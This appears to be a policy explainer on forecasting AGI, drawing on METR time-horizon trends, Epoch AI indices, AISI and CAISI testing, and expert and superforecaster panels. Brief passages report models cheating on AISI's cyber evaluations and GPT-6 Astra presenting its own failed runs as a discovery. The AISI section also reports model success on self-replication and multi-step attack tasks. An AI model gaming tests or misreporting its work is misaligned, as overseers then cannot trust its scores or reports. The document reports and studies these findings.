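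Newsroom America and Faisal both give METR's original doubling time as four months, but it was seven. A reader of either article would conclude that the pace has barely changed since 2025, when in fact the doubling time has roughly halved.

### From a growth rate to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, its length at any later time is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the starting date t₀, and d is the doubling time. Suppose an official wants to know when AI will have an even chance of completing a software task that takes a person a working month (about 167 hours). The horizon was 12 hours in February 2026. Growing from 12 to 167 hours takes log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8 doublings.

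| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's trend since 2019 | 27 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4.3 months | METR's trend since 2023, revised January 2026 | 16 months | Mid-2027 |
| 3.6 months | METR's update of November 2026 | 14 months | Spring 2027 |

The choice of doubling time moves the projected date for month-long tasks by about a year. The starting point matters at least as much, because the confidence interval for February was wide. At 4.3 months per doubling, these tasks would have come within reach in August 2026 if the true starting horizon was 66 hours, but not until late 2027 if it was 5.3 hours.

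A later result provides a check on the three rates. From February 2026 to September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the horizon should have grown to 24 hours on the seven-month trend, 37 hours on the 4.3-month trend and 46 hours on the 3.6-month trend. METR estimates Astra's horizon at about 40 hours, or a working week. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between, but the seven-month trend looks much too slow.

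The growth rate may not stay constant. METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the data from 2019 to 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. METR has seen no sign of levelling off, but it points out that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so no one can tell from the data where a ceiling might be.

There is a decent argument that growth will slow. Developers have recently made large gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. They could expand this training very quickly while it used a small part of their computing budgets, but once it uses a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, which put growth at about tenfold a year after the January revision, expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The November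 figure also works out at about tenfold a year, so it shows no slowdown yet.

Growth could also speed up if AI does more of the work of improving AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) believes this has started at Anthropic.

A moderate slowdown would delay the arrival of month-long tasks only from mid-2027 to spring 2028. This assumes that the first doubling takes 4.3 months and each later one takes 30 per cent longer than the one before, the rate of slowing Hobbs and colleagues used in their OECD scenarios. The delay is small because fewer than four doublings remain, so the slowdown has little time to compound.

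Deriving an AGI date from these dates requires deciding which horizon counts as AGI, and no measurement can settle that. The OECD paper places AI that does month-long professional tasks in its "Progress continues" scenario and includes AGI only as a variation on the faster scenario. If AGI requires a horizon of a working year (2,000 hours), the dates are later by another 3.6 doublings, which is 13 months at the fastest rate in the table and 25 months at the slowest.

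### Seven months in government documents

The *International AI Safety Report*, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) and the AI Security Institute all use the seven-month doubling time. This was METR's headline figure until January 2026, so it was reasonable for official texts to repeat it in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* came out in February 2026, a month after METR revised the figure, which left little time to rewrite a chapter. GO-Science is harder to excuse because it published its scenarios in June, five months after the revision and a month after METR warned about readings above 16 hours.

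The seven-month figure was still technically correct, because METR's revision left the trend since 2019 unchanged. But a policymaker who reads that the horizon doubles every seven months will naturally assume that this is the current rate, and GO-Science's own numbers show a faster one. It reports a rise from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is 180-fold growth, or 7.5 doublings in 23 months, at about three months per doubling. At seven months per doubling, 4 minutes would have grown to only 39 minutes.

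GO-Science rightly warns that the measurements cover only software tasks, reflect success about half the time, and are no guide to work in general. These caveats concern how much AI can do, not how fast it is improving. A reader who accepted them all could still plan for month-long tasks in 2028 instead of 2027.

Even a well-informed office would have trouble keeping its figures current. The 12-hour figure was four months old when GO-Science printed it, which is about one doubling at the recent rate. If a department uses the scenarios a year after publication, the figure will be too low by a factor of perhaps ten or more. It would be better to redo the calculation with the current horizon and doubling time from METR's website, which takes a minute.

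### Epoch AI's wider set of trends

Officials can't tell from a rising time horizon why AI is improving or whether the improvement can continue. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks both AI performance and the inputs to AI development, such as computing power for training, data, chip sales, data centres and the efficiency of training methods. The *International AI Safety Report* includes estimates of this kind for compute and electricity, which help officials judge whether developers can obtain the inputs needed for several more years of growth.

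Epoch also combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On software tests alone, Fable scored 167 and Astra scored 164.

Combining tests is harder than averaging them, because some are much more difficult than others and few models have taken them all. Epoch dealt with this for a mathematics index by borrowing a method from exam design. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a number a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

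probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the answers. These values allow a fair comparison between a model tested only on hard exams and one tested only on easy exams, provided that enough other models have been tested on both.

In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers used this mathematics index, the ECI, METR's time horizon and a set of unusual machine-learning puzzles to find out whether progress had sped up. They fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and checked how well each curve predicted the later part, mainly over the following six months. On three of the four measures, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress was two to three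 times faster on the steeper line. (For the time horizon, the researchers used its logarithm, so a straight line means steady doubling.)

Progress on the puzzles did not accelerate. Models get only five attempts at each puzzle and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained them for such conditions. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

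This supports METR's finding of a faster recent pace, but less strongly than it might seem, since one of the three accelerating measures is METR's own. Epoch also couldn't determine an exact growth rate, because several other accelerating curves fit any single measure about as well.

A more basic problem with asking whether AI is speeding up is that nobody knows whether a point near 160 on Epoch's scale represents the same improvement as a point near 130. Claude 3.5 Sonnet from mid-2024 has 130 points, GPT-5 from August 2025 has 150, and GPT-6 Astra gained another 16 in roughly the same length of time. That looks like steady progress or even a slight slowdown, but only if every point represents the same improvement. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this objection to every measure of AI, arguing that AI has no unit like the degree Celsius,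 which always represents the same amount of warming. Time horizons only partly avoid the problem. An hour is always the same length, but going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may be much easier or harder than going from 100 hours to 200.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the "loss" of 13 of its models on a fixed sample from its own code, a measure outsiders can't normally see. A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and its loss is how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to have a shared measure to base safety standards on.

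Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. An official who saw only their chart might conclude that every extrapolation from older data was now far too slow.

That would be premature, because a LessWrong contributor, gw (2026), offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and the break in the trend coincides with a model that OpenAI's president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed a problem and caught up, which was a one-time gain. The explanation fits the timing well, although gw doesn't claim to have proved it. If it is right, the loss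 will soon fall more slowly again, so another year of data should help to test it.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki and noted that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Other measures of ability haven't shown the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR offered a hypothesis for this on 5 December. Models may differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work, so better prediction needn't raise test scores at the same rate.

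The larger difficulty for a government is that the numbers come from the company whose claims it wants to check. METR can analyse the numbers but can't collect them, and companies decide what to release. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### How accurate is the time horizon?

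METR's trend has held up fairly well in statistical checks. METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it may come from a few people or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

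An error that affects all models equally shifts the projected date without changing the pace. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, AI is 1.2 doublings further from the target than it appears, which adds about five months at 4.3 months per doubling. ErnestScribbler mentions a bias that could change the pace: if METR gave its harder tasks to better workers, those tasks would look shorter than they are. METR hasn't released the data needed to test this.

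Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. The best models of early 2024 had horizons of about four minutes, so part of the very fast growth since then came from moving through the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

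The easy stretch of METR's tasks can't explain all of the recent pace. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, already had a time horizon of an hour, which is beyond that stretch. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. The recent pace therefore looks real, at least on METR's tasks.

A company could also deliberately raise its model's score. The essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that parts of the original task range contained only a few tasks, many of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer could train a model on such contests and lengthen its measured time horizon without making it better at much else. METR's larger task collection makes this harder, but the risk grows as the measure becomes more influential.

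### Does the trend apply to ordinary work?

METR tests AI agents on self-contained software tasks, which are unlike most people's work, and it concedes nearly everything critics say about this. Its tasks are "cleaner" than real jobs, and the agents did worse on messier ones. Their performance also dropped substantially when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR compares its human participants to new recruits or freelancers, because an experienced employee who knows the project would finish many of the tasks faster.

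METR's defence is that it found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the horizons there ranged from much shorter to much longer. If ordinary work follows the same pattern, the software trend is still informative, because AI will reach the same point in other jobs after a delay:

delay = doubling time × log₂(software horizon ÷ horizon on ordinary work)

If the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, a tenfold gap means a delay of 14 months. An executive's predicted date for AI doing all cognitive work might then be a year or two early, which hardly refutes the prediction. But this calculation holds only if the horizon on ordinary work doubles as fast as the horizon on software tests.

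Naam denies that it does. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI on their own staff's work. Extending METR's trend with the help of the ECI, Naam estimates that the best AI should have had an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. This is 133 times his central estimate for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about nine minutes). If both horizons grew at the same rate, a 133-fold gap would mean a delay of two and a half years. Naam argues that the delay is longer still, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

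Naam's figures deserve attention because they come from companies with an incentive to report good results, but the comparison has weaknesses. He inferred the 26.7 hours from another index; METR didn't measure it. Four months is also a short period for measuring growth. He lists the objection that some of the real tasks may be impossible, which could matter a lot at the 80 per cent level. If a quarter of the requests lack essential information, even a perfect AI would succeed only 75 per cent of the time and would have no 80 per cent horizon. The true gap is therefore probably large, but smaller than 133-fold.

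Epoch has also tested whether AI can do its own employees' jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the sort of work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and marked the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. In October, the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because a manager would have sent back every piece of work. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, ran an experiment with a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as a discovery about the models. The AI did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks needing judgment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models tested in November, including the two newest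 leaders, met the standard for an employee.

The "none passed" result is less damning than it sounds because Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart. Claude Fable 5.1 usually got that task right on the first try, and Epoch had begun to automate the work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI masters, the best models will always fail all the remaining ones. The number of tasks removed each year would be a better guide to progress than the pass rate.

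Officials can use METR's trend with some confidence to check claims about software and other tasks whose results someone can verify quickly and objectively. For work that depends on judgment, they have evidence that AI is still behind but no reliable growth rate. METR added its judgment tasks only in November 2026, and Epoch's marked trials began in October. One or two readings are too few to establish a trend, so nobody can yet use extrapolation to check an executive's claim that AI will replace research managers by 2028.

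## What government testing institutes measure and decline to date

Governments can also test AI systems themselves. A state institute can negotiate access to models before their release, and it can write test tasks that are too dangerous to publish, such as those on biological weapons. Britain and the United States both have such institutes, which report what AI can do now but do not predict when AGI will arrive.

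Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing leading models in November 2023. For two years it mainly shared the results with companies and other parts of government, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as "designed to cut through hype and misinformation". The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that the report is "not a prediction about the future". Because it makes no predictions, the report can only correct exaggerated claims about the present.

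### How AISI tests models

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 models. The simplest tests are sets of questions or puzzles that software can mark. In longer tasks, a model writes something that an expert would normally write, such as instructions for a laboratory experiment, and a grader scores it against a list of requirements. In agent tasks, the model works alone in a simulated computer network. AISI also runs "uplift" studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet.

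AISI usually runs each task ten times per model and averages the results. Its charts show the best score any model had reached by each date. They don't name models or companies, so an official can't use them to check an executive's claims about his own product.

The scores may be too low because AISI often can't train a model further for the test, limits the computing power the model uses, and doesn't always build special software around it. In one experiment, two weeks of work on that software raised a model's score on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Undetected cheating could make scores too high, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

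### What the tests showed by late 2025

AISI sorts its cybersecurity tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them. In late 2023, the best models completed less than 9 per cent of apprentice-level tasks. Two years later, the best models completed half. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years of experience. AISI also used METR's method to measure the length of cyber tasks that models could complete half the time. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, and AISI estimated that it was doubling roughly every eight months.

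In biology, people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38 per cent on a set of open-ended questions. Models overtook them in early 2024 and now score up to 60 per cent higher in relative terms, or about 61 per cent. On questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment, the best models scored almost 90 per cent higher than experts, or about 83 per cent against 44.

One uplift study asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a virology procedure. Those using AI had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing feasible instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds can sound more dramatic than probabilities. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, their odds would have been 1 to 4, and 4.7 times those odds would give the AI group a success rate of about 54 per cent.

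Models also became much better at working alone. They completed hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time in mid-2025, up from less than 5 per cent in late 2023. On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication (an AI copying itself to other computers), the best success rate rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent.

AISI doesn't conclude that these models could copy themselves in the real world, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If a model had an independent 60 per cent chance of completing each of four steps, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴). The models did best at early steps, such as obtaining computing power, and struggled with later ones. They had the same trouble with other tasks. For example, when designing a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), they could find the sequences they needed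 but had difficulty joining them in the right order.

AISI comes closest to a timeline claim in the report's introduction, where it considers it "plausible that in the coming years, this trend may lead to" AGI or other transformative AI. It defines AGI as AI that matches or surpasses people across most cognitive tasks. The sentence gives no date or probability, and the words "plausible" and "may" make it at least as hard to check as an executive's statement that something "could" happen. Still, AISI has seen the test results and neither rules out AGI nor dismisses the executives' claims.

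### The cyber estimate changes

According to the press release, the trends report would become a regular publication, but AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 doesn't include a second edition. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, is the closest thing to one, but it updates only the cyber trend.

In February 2026, two months after the trends report, AISI estimated internally that the length of cyber tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, tasks become 5.9 times longer in a year, compared with 2.8 times at the published doubling time of eight months. Part of the difference may come from the starting date, since the trends report went back to early 2023 and the new estimate begins with the first reasoning models. But an official who relied on the published figure in spring 2026 would have badly underestimated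 the recent pace.

Other measurements support the faster figure. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results over a similar period. Lyptus Research, a private safety firm, tested models with help from ten security professionals and found that cyber task lengths had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also tested its estimate by removing one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

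Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted and came close to the limit of the test. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest taking 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so AISI could tell that the model had improved but not by how much.

AISI could calculate a time horizon for these models only because it capped the text they could process at 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task. Without the cap, the models succeed so often that the calculation fails. In later work, AISI found that raising such caps changes how fast AI appears to improve, so any doubling time depends partly on the cap the tester chooses.

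Some of the model weaknesses described in the December report disappeared quickly. Models had rarely got past the first stage of a simulated attack on a computer network. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts, and it finished a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The networks were small and undefended, but long chains of steps had stopped being a reliable obstacle in about half a year.

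Despite these results, AISI declines to extend the trend. It warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a law, and that the evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

### What AI still lacked

AISI has also examined what stands in the way of AGI. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, published in autumn 2025, draws on interviews with experts inside and outside the institute, a literature review and a workshop with AISI's researchers. It identifies eight limitations that AI would have to overcome before it could reliably automate most cognitive labour. AISI's summary describes six of them, along with signs of progress to look for.

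| Limitation | Signs of progress |
|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to verify | Wins in contests that software can't mark, such as essay prizes |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer time horizons, including outside software; models that deliberately keep themselves on task |
| Complex environments | Success in field trials, such as running a vending machine at a profit |
| Reliability | Better results on long chains of reasoning; fewer invented facts |
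| Adaptability | Better use of background information; models that update themselves with new knowledge outside the laboratory |
| Original insight | More AI-generated hypotheses that hold up; AI-written papers in leading journals |

AISI wanted to study barriers that might fall fairly soon, so it mostly interviewed experts who think scaling up language models could be enough to produce AGI. It acknowledges that its list of eight limitations doesn't represent the full range of expert opinion. People who think AGI needs a fundamentally new design would probably have named deeper problems, and AI could overcome all eight limitations without changing their minds. Even some of the experts AISI chose thought AGI would require "continual learning", meaning models that keep improving from experience after release.

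Three of the limitations show how quickly such a list can go out of date. Most of the experts agreed that AI's failure to produce original insights of scientific value was a major shortcoming. AI-written papers generally recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting ones. AI has since produced original insights in mathematics, where it solved famous open problems in 2026. A computer can check a formal proof long before a leading journal's referees finish reading it, so waiting for journal acceptance would have been a slow way to find out.

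Original insight and hard-to-verify tasks, which AISI lists as separate limitations of AI, now look like largely the same one. AI has produced original work where it can get feedback on whether the work is right. It is weaker where originality means judging what is worth doing, as METR found when it asked models to design new tests.

Hard-to-verify tasks remain the clearest barrier of the three. According to AISI, developers can easily reward a model for a correct answer in mathematics or coding, but a business strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and even then nobody can be sure why. The late-2026 evidence fits this explanation. For example, when Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, they did worse on tasks that needed judgment.

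AISI's cautious assessments have proved least accurate on long tasks. It wrote that people still had an advantage on tasks longer than a few hours, but said this could change soon. It extrapolated from METR's seven-month doubling time to month-long tasks by 2030. By late 2026, the best model could do week-long software tasks about half the time, and at the recent pace it would reach month-long ones in 2027. AISI was right to flag task length as worth watching, but the pace it cited was too slow.

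### The American centre

The American testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In 2026 it became CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its title. The federal government now uses that term for AI in general, as Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, so the new name doesn't mean that the centre has found any superintelligence.

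The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mandate. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI that may threaten national security. These focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The centre also compares American AI with that of rival countries. Its mandate doesn't mention forecasting or AGI.

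Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, and CAISI said it would evaluate models before their release. But CAISI has published little about American models. It released joint tests with AISI of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model in late 2024, but the evaluations it has published since November 2025 have mainly concerned Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison.

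These evaluations can still test a developer's claims. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI used nine benchmarks, including two that weren't public, and chose them before it saw any results. It found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. Developers can choose which results to publish and can train, deliberately or not, on public tests, so CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is probably closer to the truth than DeepSeek's two months.

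CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test.

CAISI compares models across benchmarks using a simpler version of Epoch AI's exam-scoring method that treats every question as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. It expresses each model's ability in points, and every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 14 times as high (10^(460 ÷ 400)). On a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

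The same numbers give a rough measure of the pace of progress. If DeepSeek V4 was about level with GPT-5, the leading American models' odds of solving one of CAISI's tasks rose about 14-fold in roughly eight months. CAISI doesn't make this calculation, though it draws trend lines through the best models' scores. Its written findings give the lag between countries, but no rate of progress or date for AGI. Its three mathematics tests can barely measure further progress, because every model in the DeepSeek comparison scored at least 90 per cent on all of them.

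The American series may not continue, at least in public. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on leading models' capabilities. The centre still published its GLM-5.2 assessment in July, along with a joint assessment with AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by November the centre had stopped publishing its research and its officials were informally reporting to the White House.

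### Present tests and future dates

Critics can object that testing today's models reveals little about when AGI will arrive, and AISI's own results support them. In late 2023, the best models almost never completed an hour-long software task. An official who saw only that result might have dismissed the idea of AI doing a programmer's job, but within two years models completed such tasks more than 40 per cent of the time.

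Only dated, repeated tests can show whether a prediction is coming true. The 2023 result was misleading on its own but became useful once AISI had a later one to compare it with. If Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI by October 2029, an institute that runs the same tests every autumn will have results from 2027 and 2028 before the deadline. Poor results in 2028 wouldn't refute him, because models can improve suddenly, as they did on AISI's simulated attacks. But he would have to explain why he expected so much more progress in the last year.

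The reply is right in principle, but the institutes' tests only partly live up to it. Models outgrow the tests, and scores on a replacement test don't continue the earlier series. Most of the tests also concern dangerous skills, which make up a small part of cognitive work. A model could be an expert in cybersecurity and virology and still be unable to manage a team. AISI ran a pilot study on common workplace tasks, announced in February 2026, but the study measured how much AI raises workers' productivity, not whether AI could replace them.

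AISI's list of limitations covers more of what AGI would require, but the signs of progress it gives rarely include a threshold. For example, "higher validation rates" for AI-generated hypotheses could mean a rise from 5 to 6 per cent or from 5 to 90. AISI could make the list far more useful by stating in advance what result would count as overcoming each limitation and publishing scores every year.

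## Pooled forecasts from superforecasters, expert panels and forecasting platforms

Forecasters estimate how likely AGI is by a given date, which the testing institutes decline to do. They don't claim to know when it will arrive, but they argue that individual errors partly cancel out when many people answer the same question, and that scoring the answers over time shows whose probabilities deserve attention. A labour ministry that has to judge whether heavy job losses are more than 25 per cent likely could use such a probability directly.

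Pooled forecasts work well on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often the events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. This is a concern for AGI forecasts, since few events would be more consequential. The forecasts were also made hours to years ahead, while questions about AGI may stay open for decades.

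### How forecasters write, pool and score their answers

A forecasting question has to be as specific as a checkable timeline claim, but the forecasters supply the probability. An example is "Will METR report an 80 per cent time horizon of at least eight hours for any model before 1 January 2028?" Anyone can look up the answer. The question's writer also has to plan for ambiguous cases, such as METR replacing its test, as it did in November 2026, and usually appoints a judge to decide them. After the deadline, the judge "resolves" the question as yes or no.

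The forecasters' answers then have to be combined. Suppose five people give an event probabilities of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 85 per cent. The mean is 30 per cent and the median is 20. The median would still be 20 if the highest answer were 35 instead of 85. This limits the effect of an unreasonable answer, but also of a well-founded one from the only person who has read the latest results. Some groups therefore give more weight to people with good forecasting records.

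Others push the pooled answer away from 50 per cent. If the forecasters have each seen different evidence and it all points the same way, the combined evidence is stronger than any one of them realises. A common adjustment is:

adjusted probability = p^a ÷ (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

Extremizing with the exponent *a* set at 2 raises a pooled forecast of 70 per cent to 84 per cent. If the forecasters all relied on the same few sources, this adjustment only makes the pooled forecast overconfident.

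Forecasters usually score themselves with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. The comparison below is between a cautious forecaster and one who only ever says 0 or 100 per cent.

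| Event | Happened? | Cautious forecast | Squared gap | Certain forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 100% | 0 |
| B | No | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0 |
| C | No | 60% | 0.36 | 100% | 1 |
| Brier score | | | 0.16 | | 0.33 |

The certain forecaster was right about two events out of three and still did worse than a person who always says 50 per cent.

The score also discourages forecasters from exaggerating, whereas executives face no comparable penalty for exaggerating in interviews. A forecaster who believes an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.21 if he says so (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²), but a worse score of 0.27 if he says 95 per cent to sound impressive.

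Brier scores are comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions, because easy questions produce low scores. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future* that GPT-4.5, the best language model they tested on forecasting real events, scored 0.101. That score is informative mainly in comparison with the scores of superforecasters, generalists with accurate records on earlier questions, who were still modestly ahead in October 2025.

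### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

All three of those researchers work with the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the largest regular survey of this kind on AI. The survey's founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), sets out a plan to survey computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public every month. The early panel included 68 economists, most of them professors, and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

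The subjects change from month to month. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round on AI speeding up its own development. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a later round, in which panellists estimated when a major government would restrict a model's release.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) summarises the April and May 2026 survey that produced the panel's most recent AGI dates. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This standard is demanding, since AI could surpass nearly all accountants, lawyers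 and programmers and still not qualify because it fell short in one other occupation.

The institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed, so that it did not have to judge this itself. It then asked in what year this would happen, assuming that it did. The median probability was 80 per cent among both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

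A newspaper would probably report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the 2050 figure leaves out the 20 per cent chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including it gives:

chance of AGI by 2050 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent

The experts' overall chance doesn't reach 50 per cent until the late 2050s, assuming it rises in a straight line between 2050 and their 75 per cent point of 2065. Their 25 per cent chance of 2039 or earlier becomes 20 per cent overall. These figures are rough because they come from multiplying the medians of two separate sets of answers. A one-in-five chance within 13 years may well matter more to a government than the median.

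The panel also forecast METR's 80 per cent time horizon, the length of software task that models complete four times out of five. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That implies a doubling every seven months, which matches the long-run trend, but horizons in METR's data were already growing faster. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

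Their longer-term forecast is harder to explain. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would grow from 1.5 to 8 hours by autumn 2027. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown after 2026, or they didn't check that their two forecasts were consistent.

### Could six years of progress fit into two?

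The institute also worked with METR on a small pilot study, which Bengio and colleagues cite in the *International AI Safety Report*. METR (2025) asked eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters whether AI that can do AI research would make AI progress much faster.

Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

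Effective compute grows exponentially, so growth "three times as fast" means cubing the yearly growth factor. At the current rates in the *International AI Safety Report* (fivefold a year for computing power and about threefold for algorithms), effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 11 million-fold in six years. Fitting that into two years would take growth of 3,375-fold a year (15³). Participants thought that better training after pretraining was the most likely source of such a jump, and that a much faster build-up of physical computing power was unlikely.

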